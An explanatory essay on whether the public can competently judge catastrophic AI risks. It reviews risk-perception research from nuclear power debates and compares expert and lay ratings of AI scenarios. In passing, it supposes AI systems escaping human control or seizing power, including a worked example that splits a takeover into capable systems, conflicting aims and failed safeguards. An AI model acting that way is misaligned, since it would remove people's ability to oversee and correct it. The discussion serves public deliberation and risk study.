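# Whether the public can competently judge catastrophic AI risks

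## What it means to judge a catastrophic risk well

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, up to human extinction. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar examples. Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence think it also poses such a risk, because AI systems could escape human control or help someone do enormous harm. If the danger is real, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept, and in a democracy the obvious candidate is the public. But most of the public are lay people, with no professional training in the risk, and psychologists and legal scholars have argued for decades about how well lay people judge the dangers of technology.

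The argument grew out of nuclear power, which engineers and officials in the 1960s presented as clean and safe. Much of the public came to fear it anyway, and researchers set out to learn why. The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in *Perception of risk* (1987) that such research has practical value because well-intended policies may fail if regulators do not understand how people respond to hazards.

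In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's concerns with those of its own experts, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) recounts in *The Laws of Fear*. The public's top five health worries included radioactive waste, hazardous waste sites and radiation from nuclear accidents, none of which the experts rated as a high concern. The experts did rate indoor radon and indoor air pollution as high concerns, but the public ranked these last. Sunstein describes two attitudes to such disagreements. Technocrats want government to follow the evidence on questions of fact and to correct the public's mistakes. Populists think citizens' actual fears deserve weight in their own right, and they tend to distrust the experts.

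### Who would ask the public about AI

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly, and within hours Sam Altman of its rival OpenAI agreed. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang (2026), explains why this agreement does not end the race. Each company fears that a competitor will overtake it, and Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint will hand the other an advantage. Landemore and Tang liken this to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory where everyone does best by cooperating but each player stops cooperating after losing faith in the others. The players need assurance from a witness they all find credible. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds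 they use. Landemore and Tang instead propose a citizens' assembly, independent of both the companies and national governments, in which a representative group of ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate before they decide.

Other proposals involve ordinary voting. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* would ideally combine a global assembly with local referenda, though its author doubts there is time. In Bloomington, Indiana, the city council passed an ordinance banning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it, and the council needed six votes to override her (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). Politicians also read polls, including one from autumn 2026 in which over half of US voters opposed companies building such systems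 (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

Governments normally handle new technologies through existing institutions. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024), a framework for judging how democratic AI decisions are, gives several reasons why this is harder with AI: the technology is general-purpose, it changes quickly, companies and states have strong incentives to press ahead, and developers can seek out jurisdictions with lenient rules.

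### The argument for distrusting the vote

Suppose a vote does take place, on whether companies may build a system that has some small chance of killing a very large number of people. The case against relying on the result goes like this:

1. People misjudge small probabilities.
2. People do not respond to scale. A disaster that kills a hundred times as many does not strike them as anything like a hundred times worse.
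3. Fear and novelty drive people's reactions to a technology more than evidence about its dangers does.
4. Votes carry these errors into decisions.
5. Therefore public votes are a poor guide on extreme AI risks.

Sunstein supplies much of the support, although he was writing about pesticides, waste dumps and nuclear power rather than AI. He explains how private mistakes turn into law. Few people know at first hand whether a chemical is dangerous, so they rely on the views of others, who have done the same, and a mistaken belief can spread through a whole population. Because people share these errors, they do not cancel out in a vote. Officials react to the alarm, and lawmakers may back measures against dangers they privately consider slight to protect their reputations.

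In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the worst catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people. He suggests that much larger numbers, and especially extinction, trigger "a different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child respond to a threat to the whole species by saying that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. This is an observation about how people talk, and experiments would be needed to show how common the reaction is or whether it affects choices.

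Critics mainly reply that experts, meaning people who work on the technology or its risks, share these faults, and that lay judgments reflect values that a death count leaves out, such as whether people consented to a danger.

The argument's five steps also don't compare voting with whatever would replace it. The argument needs that comparison because a vote can be a poor guide and still be better than the alternative. In a later book, Sunstein proposed delegating authority to experts who are largely insulated from politics and who weigh costs against benefits. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that he had ignored cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form beliefs about danger that fit their cultural values. Some political philosophers have defended a more general version of Sunstein's idea, epistocracy, in which more knowledgeable people hold more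 political power.

### Three tests of competence

"Judging a risk well" can mean at least three things. The first is accuracy, which means giving probabilities close to the true ones. The second is sensitivity to scale, which means doing more to prevent a larger harm than a smaller one, other things equal. The third is having defensible grounds for accepting or refusing a risk, after considering who bears it, who gains from it and what people would have to give up to avoid it.

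A person can meet one of these standards and fail another. A forecaster might estimate probabilities accurately but be insensitive to scale, willing to pay the same to prevent ten thousand deaths as ten million. Another person might think an accident is ten times likelier than it is, yet respond proportionately, supporting exactly the precautions that would make sense if he were right. A third might have no idea of the odds but refuse to let a company expose her children to a danger from which only its shareholders profit. Her reason is a good one, even though she would do badly in a forecasting contest. The company's executive might know both the odds and the stakes precisely and still have no decent answer to her.

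In real disputes, it is harder to tell whether a fear reflects a factual belief or a value. At a Senate hearing in 1994, Joe Biden said that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactions do but still fear the reactor more. If Biden was right, the public had the facts right and minded one kind of death more than another. Sunstein, who quotes the remark, suspects that factual error explains much of the difference between experts and lay people. To find out, he suggests asking people how many deaths they expect from each hazard. If their estimates roughly match the experts' and they still fear different things, values may well explain the gap. If their estimates are wrong in ways that match their fears, factual mistakes probably explain much of the gap.

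He also borrows an example from the policy scholar Howard Margolis, in which people changed their minds about a risk without learning anything new about its probability. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the danger statistically small. When it emerged that the work would close the schools for weeks, the parents turned against removal. Sunstein thinks the parents failed to see the drawbacks of removal until those became obvious. That seems right, and it is a failure of the third kind, because a choice about what risk to accept is hard to defend if the person making it has considered only one side.

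The three tests bear on what the public should be asked to decide. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* would have experts say what is possible and the public deliberate on what is desirable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests, more specifically, that an assembly could meet before any emergency and set limits on what officials may do during one. That job mostly requires defensible choices about acceptable risk. A referendum on whether to ban superintelligence requires all three kinds of competence, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without some idea of the odds.

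### Expected deaths

The usual benchmark for sensitivity to scale is expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For example, a disaster that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year.

1/1,000 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year

If a disaster that would kill 10 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. A measure that halves the chance to 1 in 2,000 therefore reduces expected deaths by 5,000 a year. The 10,000 is an average over many possible years, and in 999 out of every 1,000 of them nobody dies of this cause. Over a century, though, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance adds up to about a 9.5% chance of at least one such disaster.

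Now suppose that a government can afford only one of three programs, all at the same price.

| Program | Effect | Expected deaths avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | Halves a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 10 million deaths | 5,000 |
| B | Ends an everyday hazard that kills 2,000 people every year | 2,000 |
| C | Halves a 1-in-1,000,000 yearly chance of 10 million deaths | 5 |

A is the best option when judged by expected deaths, but a voter who ignores scale will tend to miss this. If 10 million deaths feel about as bad to him as 100,000, he will value A as if it prevented only 50 expected deaths, and he will pick B. That mistake results in 3,000 more expected deaths a year.

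A voter who ignores probability makes a different mistake. A and C both halve the chance of the same disaster, so she sees no difference between them. If she has to choose between B and C, she may well choose C, giving up 2,000 lives to save an expected 5. Or she may see no point in a program that only halves the chance, because the disaster would still be possible, and insist on one that eliminates the risk. Sunstein describes a similar belief in surveys about chemicals, where many lay people treated risk as all or nothing and thought it both possible and right to eliminate it.

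Ignoring scale leads to too little protection against the largest disasters, while ignoring probability can lead to heavy spending on remote ones. A public with both faults might end up too frightened of AI or not frightened enough, and the argument for distrust does not establish which.

The arithmetic also doesn't settle what risk to accept. It counts a death from a risk someone chose to take the same as a death from a risk someone else imposed, and in the case of extinction it leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Sunstein, though sympathetic to the technocrats, says that experts who look only at the number of lives at stake are "genuinely obtuse". Someone who prefers program B without noticing the size of the disaster in A has made an error, but someone who noticed it and has a reason for their preference has a case to argue.

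### Heuristics and biases

Psychologists explain many of these errors through heuristics, which are mental shortcuts in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. A bias is an error that a shortcut repeatedly produces in the same direction.

The most important heuristic here is availability, which means judging how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein repeats a classic demonstration by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People tend to think that a page of text will have more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the next-to-last letter. It can't, because every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its next-to-last letter. But "ing" words are easier to think of, so people assume they are more common.

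Availability is often a sensible rule of thumb, because common things are usually easier to remember and the recent past may be the best guide for someone with little information. It misleads when how easily people remember an event doesn't match how often it happens. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as the memory fades, though forgetting doesn't make another earthquake less likely. Yudkowsky cites 1962 work by Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred, and that the worst recent flood seemed to set the upper limit on the losses they worried about.

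With AI, the same shortcut could lead people to overestimate or underestimate the danger. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may judge AI more dangerous, and that repeated headlines about extinction may persuade readers regardless of the evidence. They also note that no one can remember an event that wiped out humanity, which could make the risk seem smaller. They apply these points to developers and policymakers as well as the public. These are predictions from general psychology, and Davies and Roy-Stang propose studies to check whether they hold for AI.

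### Risks with a record and risks without one

We can call a judgment biased only if we have something to compare it with. The "ing" question has a right answer. For lightning, the standard is nearly as good. Officials count the deaths each year, dividing by the population gives a rate, and the next year's count will show whether that rate still holds. Lightning deaths are rare, but their frequency is known, so a person who estimates them at a hundred times the actual number is mistaken.

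An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, has never happened, but that is very weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Estimating its probability therefore requires judgments about the steps that would lead to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover requires three things: developers build systems capable of it, those systems have aims that conflict with human control, and safeguards fail to stop them. One AI researcher gives these steps probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier steps have occurred, and multiplies them to get 1%. A colleague gives 80%, 50% and 50%, and gets 20%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake or overlooked a statistic. Their final estimates differ by a factor of 20 because they disagree about each step and multiplying the probabilities compounds those disagreements.

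The case against voting opens with the premise that people misjudge small probabilities, which assumes that the probability in question is small. For AI, that is part of the dispute, since informed estimates of the chance of human extinction range from a small fraction of one percent to tens of percent. If a lay respondent says 15% and an AI researcher says 2%, the gap alone does not show that the lay respondent is wrong, since another researcher may have said 20%.

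The researcher might still be closer to the truth, and knowing how the systems work is a reason to expect that, but showing it takes further evidence. The forecasts might include claims about the next year or two that we can check against what happens. Someone might give inconsistent estimates, such as a higher chance of extinction by 2050 than by 2100, even though extinction by 2050 also counts as extinction by 2100. Or a person's reasons might come from a film.

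## Rating surveys that compared lay and expert perceptions of hazards

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr asked "How safe is safe enough?" and looked for an answer in accident statistics. Starr assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, a nearly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. If so, the current death rate from an activity shows how much risk people will accept in return for its benefits. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for this kind of inference from what people do to what they want.

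Starr compared deaths with benefits for several common industries and activities. He concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk from an activity that is twice as beneficial. He also concluded that, for equal benefits, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards they don't choose, such as food preservatives.

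But death rates show only what people put up with. Workers who breathe in asbestos because nobody told them about the danger have not shown that they find it acceptable. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a comment on Starr's results, noted that researchers could also use surveys to learn about people's preferences.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a survey in which 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members judged most current risks too high, and the activities they saw as riskier were not systematically the more beneficial ones. These results conflicted with Starr's view that society had already found the right balance between risk and benefit. The members did agree with Starr that benefits can justify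 danger. When they said what level of risk would be acceptable, they allowed more risk for greater benefits.

In this approach, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on numerical scales, then look for patterns in the answers.

### Four groups and thirty hazards

*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compared three lay groups, totaling 95 people, with 15 experts. The lay groups were League of Women Voters members and their spouses, college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional group. The experts, from around the United States, worked in risk assessment and included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist. The researchers chose them for their work on risk in general, so they were not necessarily specialists in nuclear power or any other hazard on the list.

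The researchers asked every participant to think about the deaths each activity causes, put the 30 items in order of risk, and give the least risky one a score of 10. An item judged 20 times as risky would get 200. The researchers also urged participants to cross-check their scores and adjust them until they believed the scores were right. Four of the resulting rankings appear below, with 1 as the riskiest.

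| Activity | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Risk-assessment experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The lay groups ranked nuclear power as riskier than the experts did, a well-known result that fits the view that the public fears technology more than experts do. But the experts ranked X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as riskier than the lay groups did. They also ranked surgery and non-nuclear electric power as riskier, and police work and mountain climbing as much safer.

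The lay groups also disagreed with each other. Students ranked pesticides 4th and the Active Club ranked them 15th, with the experts in between at 8th. The Active Club's ranking of nuclear power differed by seven places from that of the other two lay groups. What "the public" appears to think of a hazard therefore depends on which group is surveyed, and these three groups were not a representative sample of Americans.

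### Average years and disastrous years

To find out what people meant by their scores, the researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 activities. Some estimates, such as those for handguns and commercial aviation, came from good counts of victims, while others, including those for power plants, rested on uncertain inferences. The experts' average risk scores followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded experts treated "risk" as another word for annual deaths. The lay scores correlated only moderately with them.

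To check whether lay people knew how many people each activity kills, the researchers asked League members and students to estimate the annual deaths. Their answers were roughly in line with the technical estimates, but their risk scores didn't follow their own answers. They thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, yet they scored it as the riskiest.

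This is close to the test that Sunstein later proposed for separating factual mistakes from values, and on its face the result favors values. But estimates for an average year don't show how many deaths people expect in a disastrous one. The researchers therefore asked people to imagine that the coming year would be especially disastrous and to say how many times more deaths than usual each activity would cause, a number they called the disaster multiplier. For example, someone who expects 50 deaths in an average year and gives a multiplier of 200 expects 10,000 deaths in a disastrous one.

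Respondents expected deaths from most of the 30 activities to be little higher in a disastrous year, but they expected deaths from nuclear power to be enormously higher. Almost 40% expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and over 25% expected 100,000 or more. The US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. The researchers concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's high risk scores and its low estimated death toll.

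The lay answers are less contradictory than they look. If a reactor accident kills 100,000 people once every 50 years, nuclear power kills an average of 2,000 people a year, even though 49 of the 50 years may pass without a death. People who gave a low number for an "average year" were probably describing a year without an accident. If they also believed that an accident would kill 100,000 people, they could rank nuclear power near the top for risk without contradicting themselves, even if they judged risk by expected deaths.

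It also complicates the claim that people ignore the size of a disaster, because the size of the disaster they imagined seems to have been one of the main reasons for their alarm. But the multiplier question didn't cover how likely the disastrous year was, so the answers don't distinguish people who thought a huge accident was fairly likely from people who didn't consider the odds. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. For these people, at least, fear went along with a high estimate of the probability. Their estimate may have been badly wrong, but they hadn't ignored the probability.

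### Dread and the unknown

The four groups also used seven-point scales to rate each hazard on nine qualities: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well scientists understand it, how well the people exposed understand it, whether they can control it, whether it is familiar, whether it can kill many people at once, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable quality.

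The experts largely agreed with the lay groups about these qualities, and they too saw nuclear power as dreaded and potentially catastrophic. But *Rating the Risks* reports that the experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. The researchers could predict League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Experts and lay people could disagree about a reactor's "risk" even when they described it in much the same terms, because only lay people counted those qualities as part of risk.

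Many of the ratings were correlated. When people rated a hazard as voluntary, for instance, they usually also rated it as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method that simplifies such data by finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together and replacing each group with a single score, called a factor. Schools do something similar when they give one mark for mathematics because pupils who are good at algebra are usually also good at geometry.

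The best-known survey collected more than 50,000 ratings of 81 hazards on 18 qualities. Slovic's *Perception of risk* brought it to a wide readership in 1987. Two factors accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings. The first, dread risk, combines a lack of control, feelings of dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second, unknown risk, describes hazards that people regard as new, unobservable, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Some studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

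Researchers can plot each hazard on two axes: how much people dread it and how poorly understood it seems. Reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology are high on both. Nerve gas accidents and large dams are high on dread but seem well understood, while microwave ovens and water chlorination seem poorly understood but are low on dread. Bicycles and power mowers are low on both.

A hazard's position on the map predicted lay attitudes well, and its score on the dread factor mattered most. The higher that score, the riskier laypeople thought the hazard was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Expert judgments of risk were much less closely tied to a hazard's position on the map.

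Despite its name, the dread risk factor includes beliefs about how many people a hazard could kill and whether anyone could stop it, as well as a gut feeling. Its link to the demand for regulation therefore doesn't prove that emotion drives that demand. A person who calmly concludes that a technology could kill millions will raise its dread score, and so will someone who has only seen a frightening film. Researchers can't distinguish the two from the factor score. Whether dread itself is a good reason to regulate is a question about values.

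The ratings give less support to the idea that novelty frightens people. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, gives correlations between perceived risk and other ratings across the original 30 hazards, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is 0.68 for dread and 0.71 for the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, but 0.05 for familiarity and −0.05 for voluntariness, which Starr had thought very important.

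### Accidents as signals

A hazard's unfamiliarity seems to matter more after something goes wrong. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed no one immediately, and researchers expected few if any later cancers. But it led to stricter regulation, reduced reactor operation worldwide and more expensive construction, which together cost far more than the direct damage.

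Some analysts had tried to measure the social impact of an accident with the formula N^a, in which N is the number of deaths and a is usually greater than 1. With a = 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people counts as 1,000, ten times as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each. But the formula fails to capture the impact of Three Mile Island, because that accident caused no deaths and zero raised to any positive power is zero.

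Slovic and colleagues suggested that people also treat accidents as signals, and worry when a mishap shows that a technology is less well understood than they had thought, because worse accidents may follow. To test this, the researchers asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. Five involved familiar processes, such as a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people, or a meteorite that hits a stadium and kills 4,000. The other five could be signs of a wider problem. In one, a partial core meltdown killed one person without releasing radiation outside the plant. In another, a mysterious illness killed ten laboratory workers who handled recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources.

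The women's ratings of suffering and grief closely followed the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, and of how much effort should go into preventing a repeat, followed how informative the accident was, and the number of deaths made no difference. The study was tiny, and an effect of the death toll would have been hard to detect because the informative accidents killed at most 300 people, while the others killed as many as 4,000.

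A second study avoided that problem by holding the death toll at one or two. For each of 30 hazards, 78 students judged how far an accident of that size would serve as a warning to society. Their answers correlated 0.92 with dread and unknown risk combined, and 0.94 with how serious they thought the accident would be.

A strong public reaction to a small accident can be reasonable if the accident signals a larger danger. Suppose a fault kills one worker at a chemical plant, and investigators then find the same fault in every plant of that design. They raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Expected deaths rise from 0.1 to 100 a year. A public that responded only to the single death would be making a serious mistake. Slovic and colleagues therefore argue that any sensible safety plan should take such signals into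 account.

People have to decide what an accident signals, and they can disagree. Slovic and colleagues report that Three Mile Island convinced some people that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others saw that the containment had worked and felt reassured. A rating of how alarming people find an accident reflects the lesson they drew, but engineers have to examine the reactor to determine whether that lesson was right.

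### Sjöberg's objections

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued for years that the psychometric paradigm explains much less than its supporters believe. His main complaint was that researchers averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard and then compared the averages. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, he called the method's apparent success a "statistical illusion". Individual answers contain a lot of noise, since people misread questions, use the scales differently or have unusual opinions. Averaging cancels most of this noise, so two sets of averages can match closely even when individual people's ratings hardly match at all.

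Slovic and colleagues had already run a check of this kind on their own 95 lay participants. For each hazard, they checked whether the people who dreaded it more also rated it as riskier. The average correlation was only 0.19 (0.24 for nuclear power), compared with 0.68 across hazards. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rating that the other accounts for, so dread accounted for about 46% of the variation in perceived risk across hazards but only about 4% across people. People who rated a hazard as riskier than others did also tended to want more done about it, and this correlation was stronger, averaging 0.43.

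Slovic and colleagues called this modest support for their theory and gave reasons why the figures would be low. If nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, for example, differences in dread can't explain much about who fears it most. They also pointed to a 1982 study by Gardner and colleagues that had sought out people with very different opinions. Its 367 respondents included Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and many of the patterns found across hazards also appeared across these people. The study shows that the patterns can exist among individuals, but not how strong they are in the general population, because choosing people with such different opinions makes strong correlations more likely.

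The check removed the averaging, but it also changed the question from why people fear reactors more than bicycles to why one person fears reactors more than another does. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) used a survey in Santiago, Chile, to separate the effects of these two changes. Averaging did inflate the results, as Sjöberg had said, but switching from differences between hazards to differences between people weakened them by about as much as removing the averaging did. Part of the drop that critics had blamed on averaging therefore came from changing the question.

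Later defenders tried to explain the differences between people as well. *Participant-focused analysis* found that social and demographic background helped predict where individuals fell on the map but explained little on its own. Sjöberg was unimpressed by the newer work in general. In *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?* (2002), he criticized two recent papers for relying on weak data, including a very small convenience sample, and for drawing optimistic conclusions from models that still explained little.

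Sjöberg's alternative did better on this measure, explaining well over 60% of the variation in how risky a representative sample of Swedes thought nuclear waste was. It was based on their attitude to nuclear technology, their general sensitivity to risk and their views of one specific risk. However, attitude and perceived risk are hard to separate. Sjöberg thinks that disliking the technology makes people see its waste as dangerous, but people may also dislike it because they think the waste is dangerous. If he is right, risk ratings partly measure whether people support a technology, and correcting their beliefs about the danger may not change their votes much.

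How much the averaging problem matters depends on how the ratings are used. Researchers can reasonably use averages to predict which technologies the public will want to restrict, provided the sample represents the voters, because a referendum also adds up many people's judgments and cancels out much of the individual noise. But explaining why a particular voter supports a ban requires evidence about individuals, and the original studies were weak on that.

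Sjöberg also disputed the contrast between emotional lay people and objective experts. His *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that experts' perceptions of risk have the same structure and level as the public's, except for risks they are responsible for managing, which they judge to be far smaller. For example, CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) summarizes a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated all the hazards of nuclear technology as low. But they rated radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground, as high as the public did.

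Knowledge could explain this pattern, since people who manage a risk usually understand it best. But people who already think a technology is safe may be more willing to work on it, and those who do may come to defend it. The 1979 survey can't show which explanation is right, because its fifteen experts from mixed professions are too few to show how experts in general think, let alone how specialists in one technology differ from everyone else. Gene Rowe and George Wright later reviewed studies of this kind and found little good evidence that experts' risk judgments are more accurate than lay people's.

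### Deciding what counts as risk

The surveys are most convincing as evidence about what people mean by "risk". If a risk assessor means annual deaths and a voter means both annual deaths and the chance of a catastrophe, they can agree on every fact about a reactor and still rate its risk differently. Telling the voter how few people reactors kill each year won't change her rating if she already knows.

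One response is to make the definition explicit. Fischhoff and two colleagues, Watson and Hope, did this for energy technologies with an index that combines several kinds of harm:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a score for one component, such as deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness, dread or unknown risk, and each w is the weight that component receives. Two imaginary power sources, scored from 0 to 100 on deaths and dread alone, show how changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when the scores stay the same. Source A scores 100 for deaths and 20 for dread, and source B scores 40 and 90. If deaths get 80% of the weight and dread gets the rest, A is riskier, at 84 to 50, but if deaths get only 30%, B is riskier, at 75 to 44. Slovic and colleagues therefore describe choosing a definition of risk as a political act, and they argue that scientists should not make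 the choice alone because they have no special insight into what society should value.

Even as evidence of what people care about, the ratings depend on which concerns the questionnaire lists. People gave weight to threats to future generations when researchers included them on a questionnaire, but nobody mentioned future generations when Earle and Lindell let people describe their concerns about industrial facilities in their own words. The questionnaire may have reminded people of something they already cared about, or it may have suggested a concern they wouldn't otherwise have had.

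The surveys cannot show whether the public or the experts judged the danger more accurately, because they contain no outcomes to check the answers against. Using the experts' scores as the answer key would assume that the experts are right. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the gap between public and expert views of nuclear power did not show which was more accurate. Vivid images of disaster can make the public overestimate the risk, while experts can underestimate it because they fail to imagine some of the ways a system could fail.

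John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, made a related argument in 1976 about estimates as low as one accident in a billion years of reactor operation. He said reactors are so complicated that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis is far larger than the tiny probability the analysis produces. Suppose analysts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000,000, but there is a 1% chance that they missed something and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 91,000, roughly 11 times the analysts' estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they were wrong.

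## Rating surveys of AI risks

The 1979 survey's 30 hazards did not include AI, but researchers have since asked people to rate it in much the same way. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, gave academic AI experts and members of the German public 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, ranging from "supports me as a helper in my tasks" to "destroys humanity". The final version, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), appeared in *AI & Society*.

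The 1,100 lay participants came from a commercial panel and matched the German population in age, gender, social background and region. To recruit experts, the researchers wrote to about 450 people, including their own contacts and authors they found through AI journals and conferences, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 119 experts in the final sample, most were from Germany, half had worked in AI for five years or less, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of it. The expert results therefore describe academics, some quite junior, and may not hold for engineers at the companies that build the most powerful systems.

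Each participant rated 15 statements chosen at random. They used six-point scales to say how likely each one was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. The researchers converted the answers to scores from −100 to 100. They also asked about risk to society, but dropped that question because the answers nearly duplicated those about personal risk.

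On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Overall, the experts viewed the scenarios slightly negatively (−4) and the public more negatively (−20). These averages cover scenarios ranging from household help to extinction, and ratings of individual scenarios can differ considerably from them.

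| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts / public | Personal risk: experts / public | Overall value: experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| escapes human control | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 / −12 | 23 / 39 | −78 / −43 |
| determines warfare | 40 / 24 | 72 / 66 | −45 / −51 |
| helps criminals who misuse it | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −92 / −66 |
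| supervises our private life | 61 / 56 | 65 / 67 | −67 / −51 |
| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |

The experts saw more risk than the public did in criminal misuse, warfare, and AI that favors certain groups of people (62 against 38 on the last). The public was far more worried about self-driving cars and planes that fly themselves. The public also considered the gravest scenarios more likely than the experts did. It leaned toward expecting AI to escape human control within ten years, while the experts leaned against it.

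The experts' scores also varied more from one scenario to the next, which Brauner and colleagues take as a sign of more nuanced judgment. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, because only about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public, and small samples produce more extreme averages.

### How much risk counts

To find out what lay behind people's overall view of AI, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's scores across the 15 statements. They then fitted an equation for each group that predicts overall value from perceived risk and perceived benefit:

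Public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

Experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

The weights show how far a person's overall view moves when one rating changes and the other stays the same. If two members of the public find AI equally useful but one rates it 20 points riskier, the equation predicts that her overall view will be about 7 points lower. If they agreed about the risk but differed by 20 points on usefulness, their overall views would differ by about 14 points. For two experts, the differences are 4 and 12 points. The public therefore gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

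The public's view of AI depended about twice as much on how useful they rated it as on how risky they rated it, which suggests that fear didn't rule their view. Risk mattered more to the public than to the experts, but with only 119 experts, their weight on risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.30.

The public liked the scenarios less than the experts did because it saw more risk and less benefit, not because it weighted them differently. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' equation gives an overall value of about −20, which matches the public's actual average. (The experts' equation gives risk less weight but starts from a lower baseline, and here the two differences offset each other.) The equations don't show whether the public was wrong about the risks or the benefits.

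The weights may overstate the importance of benefit, partly because "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to many people. Members of the public who rated AI as riskier also tended to rate it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. A technology can be both dangerous and useful, so a link this strong may mean that people form a general like or dislike of AI and answer both questions based on that feeling. Someone who is afraid of AI might then rate it as less useful, and the equation would count part of her fear as a judgment about benefit.

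The comparison also changes when the researchers average scores by scenario instead of by person, much as it did in the older surveys that Sjöberg criticized. Across scenarios, risk carried almost the same weight for experts (0.48) as for the public (0.50). The half-and-a-third result therefore concerns why some people like AI more than others do, and does not show that the public is unusually sensitive to risk when comparing one use of AI with another.

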